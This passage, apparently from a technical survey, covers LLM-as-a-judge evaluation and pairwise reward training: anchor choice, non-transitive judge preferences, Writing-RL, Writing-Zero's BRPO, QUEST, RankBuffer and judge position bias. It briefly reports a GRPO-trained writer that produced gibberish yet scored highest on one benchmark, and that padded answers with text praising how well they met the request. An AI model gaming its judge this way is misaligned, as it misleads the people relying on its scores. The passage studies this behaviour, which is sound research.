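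*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of anchor matters. The experiment used the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard version 2 and the answers of 22 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Five open models each judged all 231 pairs of answers to every prompt, making 173,250 comparisons per judge and 866,250 in total.

The researchers used these verdicts to try each of the 22 models as the anchor. For each anchor, they ranked the models using only the comparisons with that anchor, then checked the result against the same judge's ranking from all pairs and against Chatbot Arena's ranking, which reflects human votes.

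They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When DeepSeek-V3 was the judge and Gemma 3 27B the anchor, tau was 0.957, so only five of the 231 pairs were ordered differently than in the all-pairs ranking. With o3 as the anchor, tau was 0.818, with 21 pairs ordered differently.

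For all five judges, o3 was the worst of the 22 anchors on both measures:

| Judge | Agreement with all-pairs ranking, best anchor | Agreement with all-pairs ranking, o3 as anchor | Agreement with human ranking, best anchor | Agreement with human ranking, o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.590 | 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.200 |
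| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.419 | 0.257 |

These figures come from the paper's full lists of anchors. Its text and summary table give slightly different ranges, but the pattern is the same.

The strongest model in the set was the worst anchor. When the researchers plotted each anchor's agreement with the all-pairs ranking against its position in that ranking, the points formed an inverted U. Models in the middle of the ranking were the best anchors, and those at the top and bottom were the worst.

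The evidence against weak anchors is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, was the second-worst anchor with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, at 0.827, but it was better than average with the two GPT-OSS judges, at 0.922 and 0.905. When the researchers repeated the test on AlpacaEval with 11 models, the worst anchor was a weak model, the old Falcon 40B. It scored 0.600, which means 11 of the 55 pairs were in the wrong order. Two mid-ranking models, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, each put only one pair in the wrong order.

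The human ranking is a rougher check, since people on Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own prompts, not to these 750. Even DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking agreed with it only moderately, at 0.495, and six of the single-anchor rankings agreed with it more closely. One of those six anchors, Qwen3 235B, was the third-worst by the other measure. The results are therefore strong evidence against using o3 as the anchor, but they don't identify a best one.

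Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the anchor matters about as much as the judge. When each judge compared all pairs, agreement with the human ranking ranged from 0.333 for Qwen3 8B to 0.514 for GPT-OSS 120B, a gap of 0.181. The gap between the best and worst anchors for a single judge was between 0.162 and 0.295, depending on the judge. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of the anchor, because the best and worst of 22 anchors will tend to lie further apart than the best and worst of five judges. The judge can matter a great deal, as on the first Arena-Hard leaderboard, where the open model Yi-34B scored 23.1 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 46.6 with Claude 3 Opus.

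### Why the strongest model was the worst anchor

On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. Counting wins and losses against o3 on those prompts gives no information about which of the other models wrote the better answer.

An anchor in the middle does better because it separates more pairs of rivals. Suppose an anchor has 20 rivals, which make 190 pairs, and the judge only declares wins and losses. A prompt separates two rivals if one beats the anchor and the other loses to it, so if $k$ rivals win, it separates $k(20-k)$ pairs. When ten win and ten lose, it separates 100 pairs, or just over half. When only one wins, it separates 19. It separates none when the anchor beats every rival or loses to every rival.

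Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call informativeness. They take every combination of a prompt and a pair of models and count how often the judge gave the two models different verdicts against the anchor:

$$I = \frac{\text{combinations with different verdicts}}{\text{all combinations}}$$

The judge uses five verdicts, so two losing answers can still receive different ones. The comparison is informative if the crow story loses slightly to the anchor and a dull story loses clearly, but not if both lose clearly. These differences between losing answers are why o3 had an informativeness of 45.5% with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, even though it beat every other model on two-thirds of the prompts. Llama 4 Maverick had 50.9%, and o3-mini had the highest rate, 61.1%, so Arena-Hard's developers had already chosen a good anchor for their hard prompts.

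More informative anchors generally produced rankings closer to the all-pairs ranking, and informativeness accounted for about 59% of the variation between anchors. Informativeness is more useful for identifying bad anchors than for finding the best one. For example, Gemma 3 27B produced the most accurate ranking with DeepSeek-V3, even though 12 other anchors were more informative.

Developers can estimate how informative an anchor is from a small sample before running a full benchmark. With ten prompts and at least three models, the estimates correlated at 0.86 or higher with those from the full dataset, and the strongest and weakest models were always among the three least informative anchors.

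### How many prompts a close comparison needs

Uninformative comparisons make a benchmark effectively smaller. Suppose a developer has compared models A and B with the same anchor and wants to know whether A is better than B. A sign test excludes the prompts on which A and B received the same verdict and counts how often A did better on the rest. If the models are equally good, A should do better on about half of the remaining prompts.

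Suppose A's true share is 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this advantage, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equal, the developer needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 617$$

informative prompts. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. If only 45% of prompts are informative, as with o3, the developer needs 617 / 0.45, or about 1,370 prompts. Arena-Hard has 750.

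Larger differences are much easier to detect:

| A's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total prompts at 61% informativeness | Total prompts at 45% informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Even with the most informative anchor, the benchmark has too few prompts to detect the 55% advantage reliably, though it would have enough to detect a 60% advantage with any of the anchors. A test that also uses the size of the difference between verdicts needs fewer prompts than the sign test. In a simulation with average informativeness, it needed 930 instead of 1,143.

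These totals are approximate because they apply an average rate to every pair of models. Two models that are close in quality probably receive the same verdict more often than average, so the developer may need even more prompts to tell them apart.

More prompts bring most anchors closer to the accuracy of comparing all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, average agreement with the human ranking rose with the number of prompts, and at around 600 prompts it was close to that of the all-pairs ranking. With o3 as the anchor, agreement stayed far below that level. Adding more anchors also helped, but the average gain was smaller than the difference between starting with the strongest model and starting with a random one.

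### Preferences that form a circle

Ranking models through an anchor assumes that preferences are transitive. If A beats the anchor and the anchor beats B, then A should also beat B. A judge can break this rule if it uses different criteria in different comparisons.

In the earlier circle of preferences among the lost-key stories, the piano might beat the locksmith for being more moving, the locksmith beat the crow for its neater ending, and the crow beat the piano for being funnier. Each anchor then produces a different ranking:

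| Anchor | Beats the anchor | Loses to the anchor | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | Crow | Locksmith | Crow, piano, locksmith |
| Locksmith | Piano | Crow | Piano, locksmith, crow |
| Crow | Locksmith | Piano | Locksmith, crow, piano |

Each story ranks first once and last once. The judge's verdict on each pair is the same throughout, and none of the three rankings is more correct than the others.

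*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looks for this problem in AlpacaEval, using 20 models and GPT-4 Turbo as the main judge. Each model served as the anchor in turn, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models held the same position in all of them. On average, 61% kept their position between any two rankings. Counting unchanged positions is a strict measure, because a model that moves from tenth place to fifth also pushes five others down by one.

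Three models rarely beat one another in a circle across the whole benchmark. The researchers found no such circles when they averaged the judge's verdicts over both orders and repeated each judgement. They found one when they used a single judgement per pair in a random order: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Even when preferences don't form a circle, the win rates can be inconsistent with each other. GPT-4 Turbo won half of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4 Turbo should then beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Small discrepancies like this can reverse the order of two closely matched models when the anchor changes.

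On individual prompts, GPT-4 Turbo was inconsistent more often when the models were close in quality. Its verdicts broke the rule on 8.5% of prompts for three similar models and 4.0% for three models far apart. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker judge, broke it on 21–23% of prompts regardless of the gap. But Xu and colleagues counted any probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and many of the violations involved ties, such as A beating B and B beating C while A tied with C. Without this tie range, the rates fell below 3% for both judges.

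Asking the judge to reason before deciding made its verdicts less consistent. For the three similar models, the number of prompts with inconsistent verdicts rose from 68 to 153 out of 805. The researchers suspect that reasoning leads the judge to rely more on its own criteria, which may differ between comparisons.

Non-transitivity probably isn't the only reason the 20 rankings differed. An anchor that beats nearly every other model would give unstable rankings even with a perfectly transitive judge, because a few chance wins would decide the order of the weaker models. Xu and colleagues didn't separate this effect from the judge's non-transitivity.

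### Choosing an anchor or avoiding one

Xu and colleagues propose comparing all pairs of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. When both methods used length-controlled win rates, this raised Kendall's tau with the human ranking from 0.821 under AlpacaEval's usual method to 0.863. To save money, they also tested a tournament in which a new model is compared first with a random opponent and then, after each result, with the remaining model whose estimated strength is closest to its own. This in effect finds suitable anchors for each model separately. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes five opponents instead of 20, and the rankings were almost as accurate.

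Don-Yehiya and colleagues also advise against a single anchor when there is an alternative. With three models, comparing all pairs takes no more comparisons than comparing each with an outside anchor. A developer who wants to know whether a change to a training method helped can compare the new version directly with the old one, without ranking any other models. For a full leaderboard, they recommend a middling model as the anchor and suggest publishing its informativeness with the results.

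Whether an anchor model is middling depends on which models are being compared. An anchor that suits 22 assorted models would be too weak for comparing the best three, so the anchor has to change as the models improve.

### Recognising excellence and ranking weaker answers

A very good anchor can still be useful for showing that a new model is excellent. If the new model wins half its comparisons with o3, the judge rates its answers about as good as o3's. A score of 50 against a mediocre model would be much less impressive. But a strong anchor doesn't work well for showing which of two weaker models is better.

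Suppose two models write answers with Bradley–Terry scores of 0 and 1 on every prompt. Against an anchor with a score of 6, they would win about 0.2% and 0.7% of their comparisons, or two and five wins in 750, so a few mistaken verdicts could reverse their order. Against an anchor with a score of 0.5, they would win about 38% and 62%, or 283 and 467 wins in 750, which makes the same gap between the models much easier to see.

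Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked models by their results over hundreds of prompts. They had no labels showing which answers met the standard for each prompt, so none of this tests whether individual answers are acceptable.

The two tasks can also need different references. The best anchor for a ranking is a model in the middle of the group being ranked, but the acceptability test is easiest with a reference close to the standard. If every model in the group writes excellent stories, the middle one will be a good anchor for ranking them but too far above the standard to be a convenient reference for the acceptability test.

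## References as opponents in training: Writing-RL and Writing-Zero

An anchor from the middle of the group works well for a benchmark, but in training it won't stay in the middle, because the policy improves. A policy that beats a reference half the time at first may win almost every comparison a few hundred steps later, leaving it nothing more to learn from that reference. Two systems from June 2025 handle this problem differently. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li et al., 2025) prepares several references for each prompt and brings in a stronger one whenever the policy wins. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang et al., 2025) uses no outside references and compares the policy's responses with one another.

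### A stronger reference after each win

Lei and colleagues trained models to write long pieces, including stories, academic texts, business reports and legal documents. They started from versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B already trained to imitate a large set of writing examples. For each prompt, they collected one response from the starting policy and one from each of four stronger models: Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. A critic model trained to grade writing scored all five responses.

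These scores also determined which prompts to use. If the policy's story scored 6 and the best rival's scored 8.5, the prompt had a "learning potential" of 2.5. The researchers discarded prompts on which every stronger model did badly, then kept the 3,000 with the most potential. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes a response to a prompt.
2. The judge, Qwen-Plus, compares it with the prompt's current reference. At the start, this is the lowest-scoring of the five.
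3. The policy earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. An algorithm called PPO, one of the older methods that GRPO simplifies, then updates the policy.
4. After a win, the next reference up replaces the beaten one. After a tie or a loss, the reference stays.

The researchers included the starting policy's own response as a reference so that the policy would have an opponent it could beat early in training. Each prompt advances to a stronger reference separately, so the policy's lost-key story may be compared with Claude's while its legal letter has yet to beat the starting policy's.

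The algorithm never moves back to a weaker reference, so one mistaken verdict can move the policy to a stronger one too early. Training ran for about 400 steps with 32 prompts each, which makes about 12,800 responses, or about four per prompt. Even a policy that won every comparison would reach the strongest reference only on its fifth attempt at a prompt, so most of the training must have used the weaker references.

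### A deliberate handicap

The judge always reads the reference before the policy's response. Judges often favour the response they read first, and Lei and colleagues wanted the policy to overcome that disadvantage. Using only one order also halves the number of judge calls.

The size of the handicap depends on the judge. If the judge picked the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time, the policy would win only 40% of comparisons with an equally good reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it would need a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, to win half. If the judge favoured the second response instead, placing the reference first would give the policy an advantage and promote it too soon.

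Qwen-Plus agreed with human judges 75% of the time, compared with 82% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76% for DeepSeek-R1 and 70% for GPT-4o. It was much cheaper than Claude or GPT-4o, with judging fees of about 54 dollars for a full training run. The researchers also avoided GPT and Claude models because benchmarks often use them as judges, and training a policy with the same judge could inflate its scores. When they replaced Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-V3, the trained policy's average over three writing benchmarks barely changed, from 84.49 to 84.30.

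### Competing with the references or imitating them

The researchers also fine-tuned the same starting policies to imitate high-quality references from the training set. This barely changed their benchmark averages, which went from 82.17 to 82.00 for the Qwen policy and from 84.04 to 84.07 for the Llama policy. Training the policies to compete with the references raised the averages to 84.49 and 87.29.

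In the RefEval study, by contrast, imitating references from a stronger model produced large gains. Much of the difference is probably due to the starting points, since Lei and colleagues began with policies that had already learned from similar examples, which they describe as data saturation.

The critic that ranked the references also scores responses on WritingBench, one of the three benchmarks, so results on it are not fully independent of the training. However, the Llama policy also improved from 77.70 to 82.67 on a creative-writing benchmark that uses a different judge, and human annotators who compared responses to 100 prompts preferred the trained models.

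Changing the reference during training accounts for just under half of the Qwen policy's gain. With the references mixed together and no schedule, its average rose from 82.17 to 83.41. A fixed schedule with an easier and a harder stage reached 83.83. The adaptive schedule scored 0.66 points higher than the fixed one, which is not much larger than the variation between repeated evaluations.

### How strong the opponent should be

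In a separate experiment, Lei and colleagues kept the reference for each prompt fixed throughout training. They measured the Qwen policy on WritingBench alone:

| Fixed reference | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| The policy's own earlier response | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus's response | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1's response | 86.15 |
| The best available response | 82.51 |

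Training against the best response left the policy worse than before. The researchers attribute this to unstable training, caused by too few wins early on. Similarly, in the anchor experiment, the strongest model was the worst anchor.

A judge's mistakes may add to the problem. Suppose the policy's response is better than the reference 5% of the time and the judge gets one verdict in ten wrong. In 100 comparisons, the policy would get about 4.5 deserved wins and 9.5 undeserved ones, so about two-thirds of the rewards would go to worse responses. Against an equal opponent, it would get 45 deserved wins and 5 undeserved. Real judges probably make fewer mistakes when one response is much better, but deserved wins are also rarer then.

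Training with the policy's own earlier response as the opponent gave a score of 86.80, only 0.18 below the best in the table. This is surprising because Lei and colleagues say that weak references halt progress once the policy beats them easily. For a training run of this length, avoiding a reference that is far too strong seems to matter more than finding a strong one.

The same paper reports that pairwise rewards beat pointwise ones, 86.98 to 84.50. But the pairwise judge also had a reference to read, so this result doesn't separate the benefit of comparing two responses from the benefit of seeing a good one.

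### Training the Writing-Zero judge

Jia and colleagues at Alibaba's Quark trained their own judge from Qwen3-32B-Base. They started with about 200,000 pairs of responses with a recorded preference, of which 30,000 involved writing. They used the full set to train a reward model that outputs a numerical score, then rescored the writing pairs with it. They kept about 10,000 pairs in which the preferred response scored high and well above the other.

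For each pair, the judge writes criteria suited to the request, compares the responses and gives each a score from 0 to 10. To teach it this format, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 pairs in both orders. Claude gave the higher score to the first response about 60% of the time, although each response came first equally often. They kept only the pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, which left 500 pairs, or 1,000 examples counting both orders. They then trained the base model once on these examples.

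Reinforcement learning then improved the judge's verdicts. If $S_c$ is the score it gives the preferred response and $S_r$ the score it gives the rejected one, its accuracy reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \min\left(1, \dfrac{S_c - S_r}{2}\right) & \text{if } S_c > S_r \\ 0 & \text{if } S_c = S_r \\ -1 & \text{if } S_c < S_r \end{cases}$$

A correct verdict of 8 to 6 receives a reward of 1, and a correct verdict of 7.5 to 7 receives 0.25. A wrong verdict receives a penalty of 1, however small the gap between the scores. A separate format reward checks that the scores stay between 0 and 10.

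The margin is meant to make the judge more sensitive to small differences, but it also encourages it to exaggerate them. If the judge's choice has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.25 when it separates the scores by half a point, and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 when it separates them by two. A two-point gap therefore gives the highest expected reward even when the choice is little better than chance. This makes the gap a poor measure of confidence, so it couldn't replace the verdict probability in the acceptability test. Writing-Zero uses only the sign of the gap when it trains the writer.

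To counter position bias, the researchers also weighted the judge's correct verdicts. If the better response came first, they multiplied the advantage by

$$w = \frac{\text{verdicts in the batch for the second response}}{\text{half the batch}}$$

and if it came second, they used the number of verdicts for the first response instead. In a batch with 60 verdicts for the first response and 40 for the second, a correct choice of the first has a weight of 0.8 and a correct choice of the second has a weight of 1.2. The judge therefore learns more from correct verdicts that go against its current habit.

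Although Claude favoured the first response, the new judge initially favoured the second. A handicap like the one in Writing-RL is therefore risky, because it depends on the judge favouring a particular position. Reinforcement learning on balanced data brought the share of verdicts for the first response close to 50% even without the weights. The weights made that share vary less from batch to batch.

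The researchers had to stop training the judge early because, by the later stages, they were skipping over 95% of the pairs. They skipped any pair that the judge got right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt, since such pairs give GRPO no signal. On two in-house tests of Chinese writing, the judge agreed with 57.5% and 54.8% of the labels, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the model that outputs a number.

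### A random opponent from the same group

For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses and the system picks one at random as a temporary reference. The judge compares the whole group with it. Each response $i$ gets

$$A_i = R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{ref}} \text{ in every vote} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The new method, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), uses this reward directly as the advantage, without GRPO's normalization.

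Jia and colleagues considered using the best response from an earlier round as the reference, but the policy would soon outgrow it. A current response is always close to the policy's present level. It can still be an unusually good or bad one, so BRPO discards a group if its rewards are too one-sided, which means that

$$\frac{\left|\sum_i R_i\right|}{G} > 0.6$$

where $G$ is the number of responses.

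Suppose the policy writes eight stories about a lost key, and the judge ranks them consistently with no ties. If the randomly chosen reference is the best story, none of the other seven beats it. The reference only ties with itself, so all eight stories get −1. The average of −1 is beyond the limit, so BRPO discards the group. Without that filter, training would make every story less likely, including the best.

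If the reference is the fourth-best story, the top three get 1 and the other five, including the reference, get −1. The average is −0.25, so the group stays. Training makes the top three stories more likely and the rest less likely. The fourth and eighth stories get the same penalty, although the fourth is much better.

The full set of possibilities is:

| Rank of the reference | Stories that get 1 | Stories that get −1 | Average reward | Group kept? |
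|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | −1.00 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | −0.75 | No |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | −0.50 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | −0.25 | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 0.75 | No |

### Whether the rewards average to zero

Jia and colleagues say that BRPO's advantages have an expected value of zero and so need no further normalization. But each reference is equally likely, and the average over all eight rows of the table is −0.125 because the reference ties with itself. If the reference were left out, each remaining comparison would be as likely to be a win as a loss, and the average would be zero.

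The filter also corrects the imbalance in this example, because the five rows it keeps average exactly zero. The same is true for groups of 16, the size the researchers use to illustrate the filter. The claim therefore holds after filtering if the judge is consistent and never gives two different responses the same score.

Ties between different responses can break this balance because they count as losses for both. Extra votes can also break it. If two stories are equally good and each vote is a coin toss, the story compared with the reference wins half the time with one vote, so its average reward is 0. With two votes, it has to win both, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average reward falls to −0.5.

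A small shift in the average reward does limited harm. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the average direction of training unchanged, although it makes individual updates noisier.

The filter has a more noticeable drawback. With a consistent judge, BRPO would discard three of every eight groups after generating and judging their stories, and seven of every 16 with the larger group size. In the groups it kept, the two best of eight stories would always get a reward of 1, so the policy would never learn which of the two was better.

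A random opponent from the same group also provides no information about the acceptable set, so BRPO can steer the policy towards better stories but can't measure whether they meet the standard. It shares GRPO's weakness of reinforcing the best of a bad group, and it penalises some stories even if all eight are excellent.

### Results of Writing-Zero

BRPO raised Qwen3-32B-Base from 6.89 to 8.29 out of 10 on WritingBench. On the team's own test of 211 requests, scored by a reward model trained for that test, it rose from 1.23 to 3.84. Qwen's official instruction-tuned version scored 8.64 on WritingBench and 3.32 on the team's test. Writing-Zero has "Zero" in its name because the base model was not fine-tuned on writing examples before BRPO.

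The researchers also trained the base model with GRPO and the reward model that outputs a number. Early in training, some of the trained model's responses turned into gibberish. It scored only 2.83 on the team's test but 8.87 on WritingBench, the highest score of all. This discrepancy casts some doubt on the experiments in Writing-RL that rely on WritingBench alone.

Even apart from the gibberish, the GRPO model had learned to pad its responses. They were about 45% longer than Writing-Zero's and contained seven times as much text explaining how well they met the request.

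A second experiment started from an already fine-tuned policy. Human evaluators preferred the BRPO version to the starting policy in 47 of 166 cases, preferred the starting policy in 13 and saw no difference in the rest. Against a version trained with GRPO and the number-output reward model, BRPO won 28, lost 18 and tied 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In one example, a user wanted a farewell card for a cat after 15 years together. The GRPO version wrote four cards and an analysis of their design. The BRPO version wrote a single poem but also added a five-point explanation.

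The judge that produced the better writer was less accurate on the writing tests, which is a reason not to choose a judge by accuracy alone. But the two versions used different reward models and training algorithms, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the random reference contributed.

### A graded score against a strong reference

*QUEST*, from May 2026, ran into both problems that these systems try to avoid. Its pointwise scores bunched near the maximum, and then its model lost almost every comparison with a much stronger teacher. The losses made the scores useless for reinforcement learning and for choosing which demonstrations the model should imitate.

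The developers kept a strong reference but replaced the win-or-lose verdict with a graded score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a reference report for each question. The judge reads it beside the new report and rates both from 0 to 10 on a list of criteria. The criteria fall under four headings, which are instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. A weighted average gives each report an overall rating $J$ between 0 and 1, and the relative score is

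$$s = \frac{J_{\text{new}}}{J_{\text{new}} + J_{\text{ref}}}$$

The relative score is 0.5 when the two reports are equally good. The developers then convert this score into one of five rewards. The middle column below expresses each score range as the new report's rating divided by the reference's.

| Relative score | New report's rating as a share of the reference's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 100% or more | 1 |
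| 0.475 to 0.5 | 90–100% | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 82–90% | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 74–82% | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | Below 74% | 0 |

If the new report has a rating of 0.68 and the reference has 0.80, the relative score is 0.46 and the reward is 0.5. Under the earlier rule, this report would have lost to the reference and received no reward. Under the new rule, the policy's reward increases as its reports' ratings approach the reference's, even while they are still well below it.

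This is similar to the acceptability test. For open-ended tasks, *QUEST* also kept demonstrations for imitation if their relative score was at least 0.475, or about 90% of the reference's rating. But the relative score is a ratio of ratings, not a probability of winning, so the cut-offs derived from the Bradley–Terry model don't apply to it. Finding the relative score at which reports become acceptable would still require human labels.

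The method has two limits. A report that far surpasses the reference earns no more than one that matches it, so the reward gives the policy no incentive to surpass the reference. Generous ratings can also hide differences in quality. Ratings of 0.90 and 0.95 give a relative score of 0.49 and a reward of 0.75, even if the judge would always prefer the second report.

The final reward also depends on citations:

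$$R = 0.75\,r + 0.25\,f\,r$$

Here $r$ is the reward from the table and $f$ is the share of checkable citations whose sources support them. A report with $r = 0.5$ and $f = 0.8$ earns 0.475. Because $r$ multiplies both terms, a report with a low $r$ earns a low final reward even if all its citations are supported.

Reinforcement learning substantially improved *QUEST*'s reports. The final 35-billion-parameter model scored 48.2 on DeepResearch Bench, slightly above the 47.0 of OpenAI's research agent. The training also included factual tasks and citation checks, so the gain doesn't come from the new scoring rule alone.

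### Ranking the whole group

Other work in 2026 tried to recover the information lost when responses are compared with a single opponent. ArenaRL ranks a group of responses through a tournament. In the version that *RankBuffer* (2026) tested, the judge first compares seven responses with the eighth, much as BRPO does. The results seed a knockout tournament of seven more matches. The judge evaluates every match in both orders, so a group of eight needs 28 calls.

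*RankBuffer* proposes a method that takes less compute. It stores several references for each prompt, ordered from worst to best, and asks the judge where each new response belongs among them. If two or more responses get the same position, one more call to the judge ranks them. The method then assigns evenly spaced rewards by rank, from −1 for the worst response to 1 for the best. In a group of eight, the fourth-best response always gets 0.14, whereas BRPO might give it 1 or −1.

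The stored references change as the policy improves. The list began with four responses per prompt from Nectar, a public dataset of ranked answers. A response that beats all the references joins the top of the list, and the method removes a reference from the middle if no response has ranked next to it for three passes through the data. By the end, the policy had written most of the references at the top.

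The paper compared several methods using the same policy (Qwen3-8B), the same judge and 4,000 groups of eight responses. One of these methods, RRC, has a version that compares every pair in the group and a version that compares each response with seven fixed references. The calls per group below count only successful calls, averaged over the 4,000 groups, so they can be slightly lower than planned.

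| Method | Judge calls per group | Judge tokens (millions) | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores with GRPO | 7.8 | 25 | 53.1 |
| RankBuffer | 9.2 | 89 | 57.3 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 21.0 | 157 | 56.8 |
| ArenaRL | 25.3 | 155 | 57.5 |
| RRC, every pair | 26.0 | 201 | 57.7 |
| RRC, seven fixed references | 54.7 | 201 | 51.6 |

The ranking methods that compare the policy's own responses all did better than pointwise scoring, with small differences between them. *RankBuffer* needs few extra calls, but it uses about 3.5 times as many tokens as pointwise scoring because the judge reads the stored references each time. The claim that it uses less than half the tokens of RRC's every-pair version is less certain. The paper lists identical token totals for both versions of RRC, although one made twice as many calls, so at least one total is probably wrong.

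The version with seven fixed references used the most compute and did worse than scoring without any comparison. Its references came from Nectar, and the policy's answers had probably become better than them. The original RRC design instead draws its references from a model, so the result is stronger evidence against outdated references than against RRC itself.

Updating the references didn't always help either. Freezing RankBuffer's Nectar-based list after the first pass lowered the average from 57.3 to 55.0, but freezing a list that started with the policy's own early responses raised the average from 55.3 to 56.5. References that start close to the policy's level may need less updating.

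The judge that supplied the training rewards also scored all four benchmarks. Some of the gains could therefore come from learning that judge's preferences, and methods that extract more information from the judge would benefit most.

Comparing responses within a group takes the fewest judge calls when they are paired off at random. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* does this for role-play. The judge reads each pair in both orders, so a group of eight makes four pairs and takes eight calls. If the judge is consistent, the fourth-best response has a four-in-seven chance of winning, because four of its seven possible partners rank below it.

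The shortest winning response gets the full reward, and each longer one gets a share equal to the shortest winner's length divided by its own. Winning responses of 40, 50 and 80 words would get 100%, 80% and 50% of the reward. A second reward goes to responses that differ in meaning from the rest of the group, to stop the policy from writing the same kind of answer every time.

The paper reports better role-play than PPO and GRPO with policies of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, and about 30% more distinct clusters of responses per group. The second reward directly encourages this variety. If the judge changes its choice when the order of the two responses is swapped, both drop out of the update, so verdicts that depend only on position don't affect the policy.

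## Position bias and what swapping the order corrects

Several of the systems described so far have the judge read each pair of responses twice, in opposite orders, because of position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. If a judge picks the piano story when it comes first and the crow story when that comes first, its verdicts depend more on the order of the stories than on their content.

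### Two measures of the bias

Developers usually measure position bias by showing a judge each pair of responses in both orders. Consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same response both times. The first-place share is the share of all verdicts that go to the response shown first, and it should be 50%.

Position bias can lower a judge's consistency without showing up in its first-place share. A judge that always picks the first response has a consistency of 0% and a first-place share of 100%. A judge that always picks the first of two stories and the second of two legal letters also has a consistency of 0%, but on an even mix of stories and letters its first-place share is 50%, the same as an unbiased judge's.

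If there are no ties, the measures are related by

$$\text{first-place share} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{F - S}{2}$$

where $F$ is the share of pairs in which the first position wins both times and $S$ is the share in which the second does. A first-place share of 69% therefore means that at least 38% of the pairs changed winner after the swap. A share of 50% says nothing about how many did.

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) add a third measure, repetition stability, which is how often a judge gives its most common answer when it reads the same prompt several times. A judge with low stability may change its verdict by chance after a swap. They also propose a "preference fairness" score, which runs from −1 for a judge that always favours the first position to 1 for one that always favours the second. The formula simplifies to $S - F$, so without ties it carries the same information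 as the first-place share.

### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first measurements of position bias on MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice to produce pairs of very similar answers, then showed each pair to three LLM judges in both orders.

| Judge | Consistent (%) | Favoured first position (%) | Favoured second position (%) |
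|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 23.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 65.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 |

The prompt already told the judges to avoid position bias. A shorter prompt without that warning lowered GPT-4's consistency only to 62.5%, so the warning had little effect. Claude v1's bias came partly from the label "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2% and it favoured the second position more often than the first. They suspected that position bias came from the training data or from the models' left-to-right processing of text, but they didn't test either explanation.

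*Judging the Judges* covered 15 judges, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 judgements. Each judge compared the answers of many models with those of one fixed baseline. The capable judges' position bias was too regular to be due to chance, but the same judge could favour the first position on one task and the second on another.

More recent judges vary widely in position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them on MT-Bench, showing each pair of answers in both orders. The table shows how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%, but not in which direction, and how much the judge agreed with human labels beyond chance (Cohen's kappa).

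| Judge | Distance from 50% (points) | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.447 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.489 |
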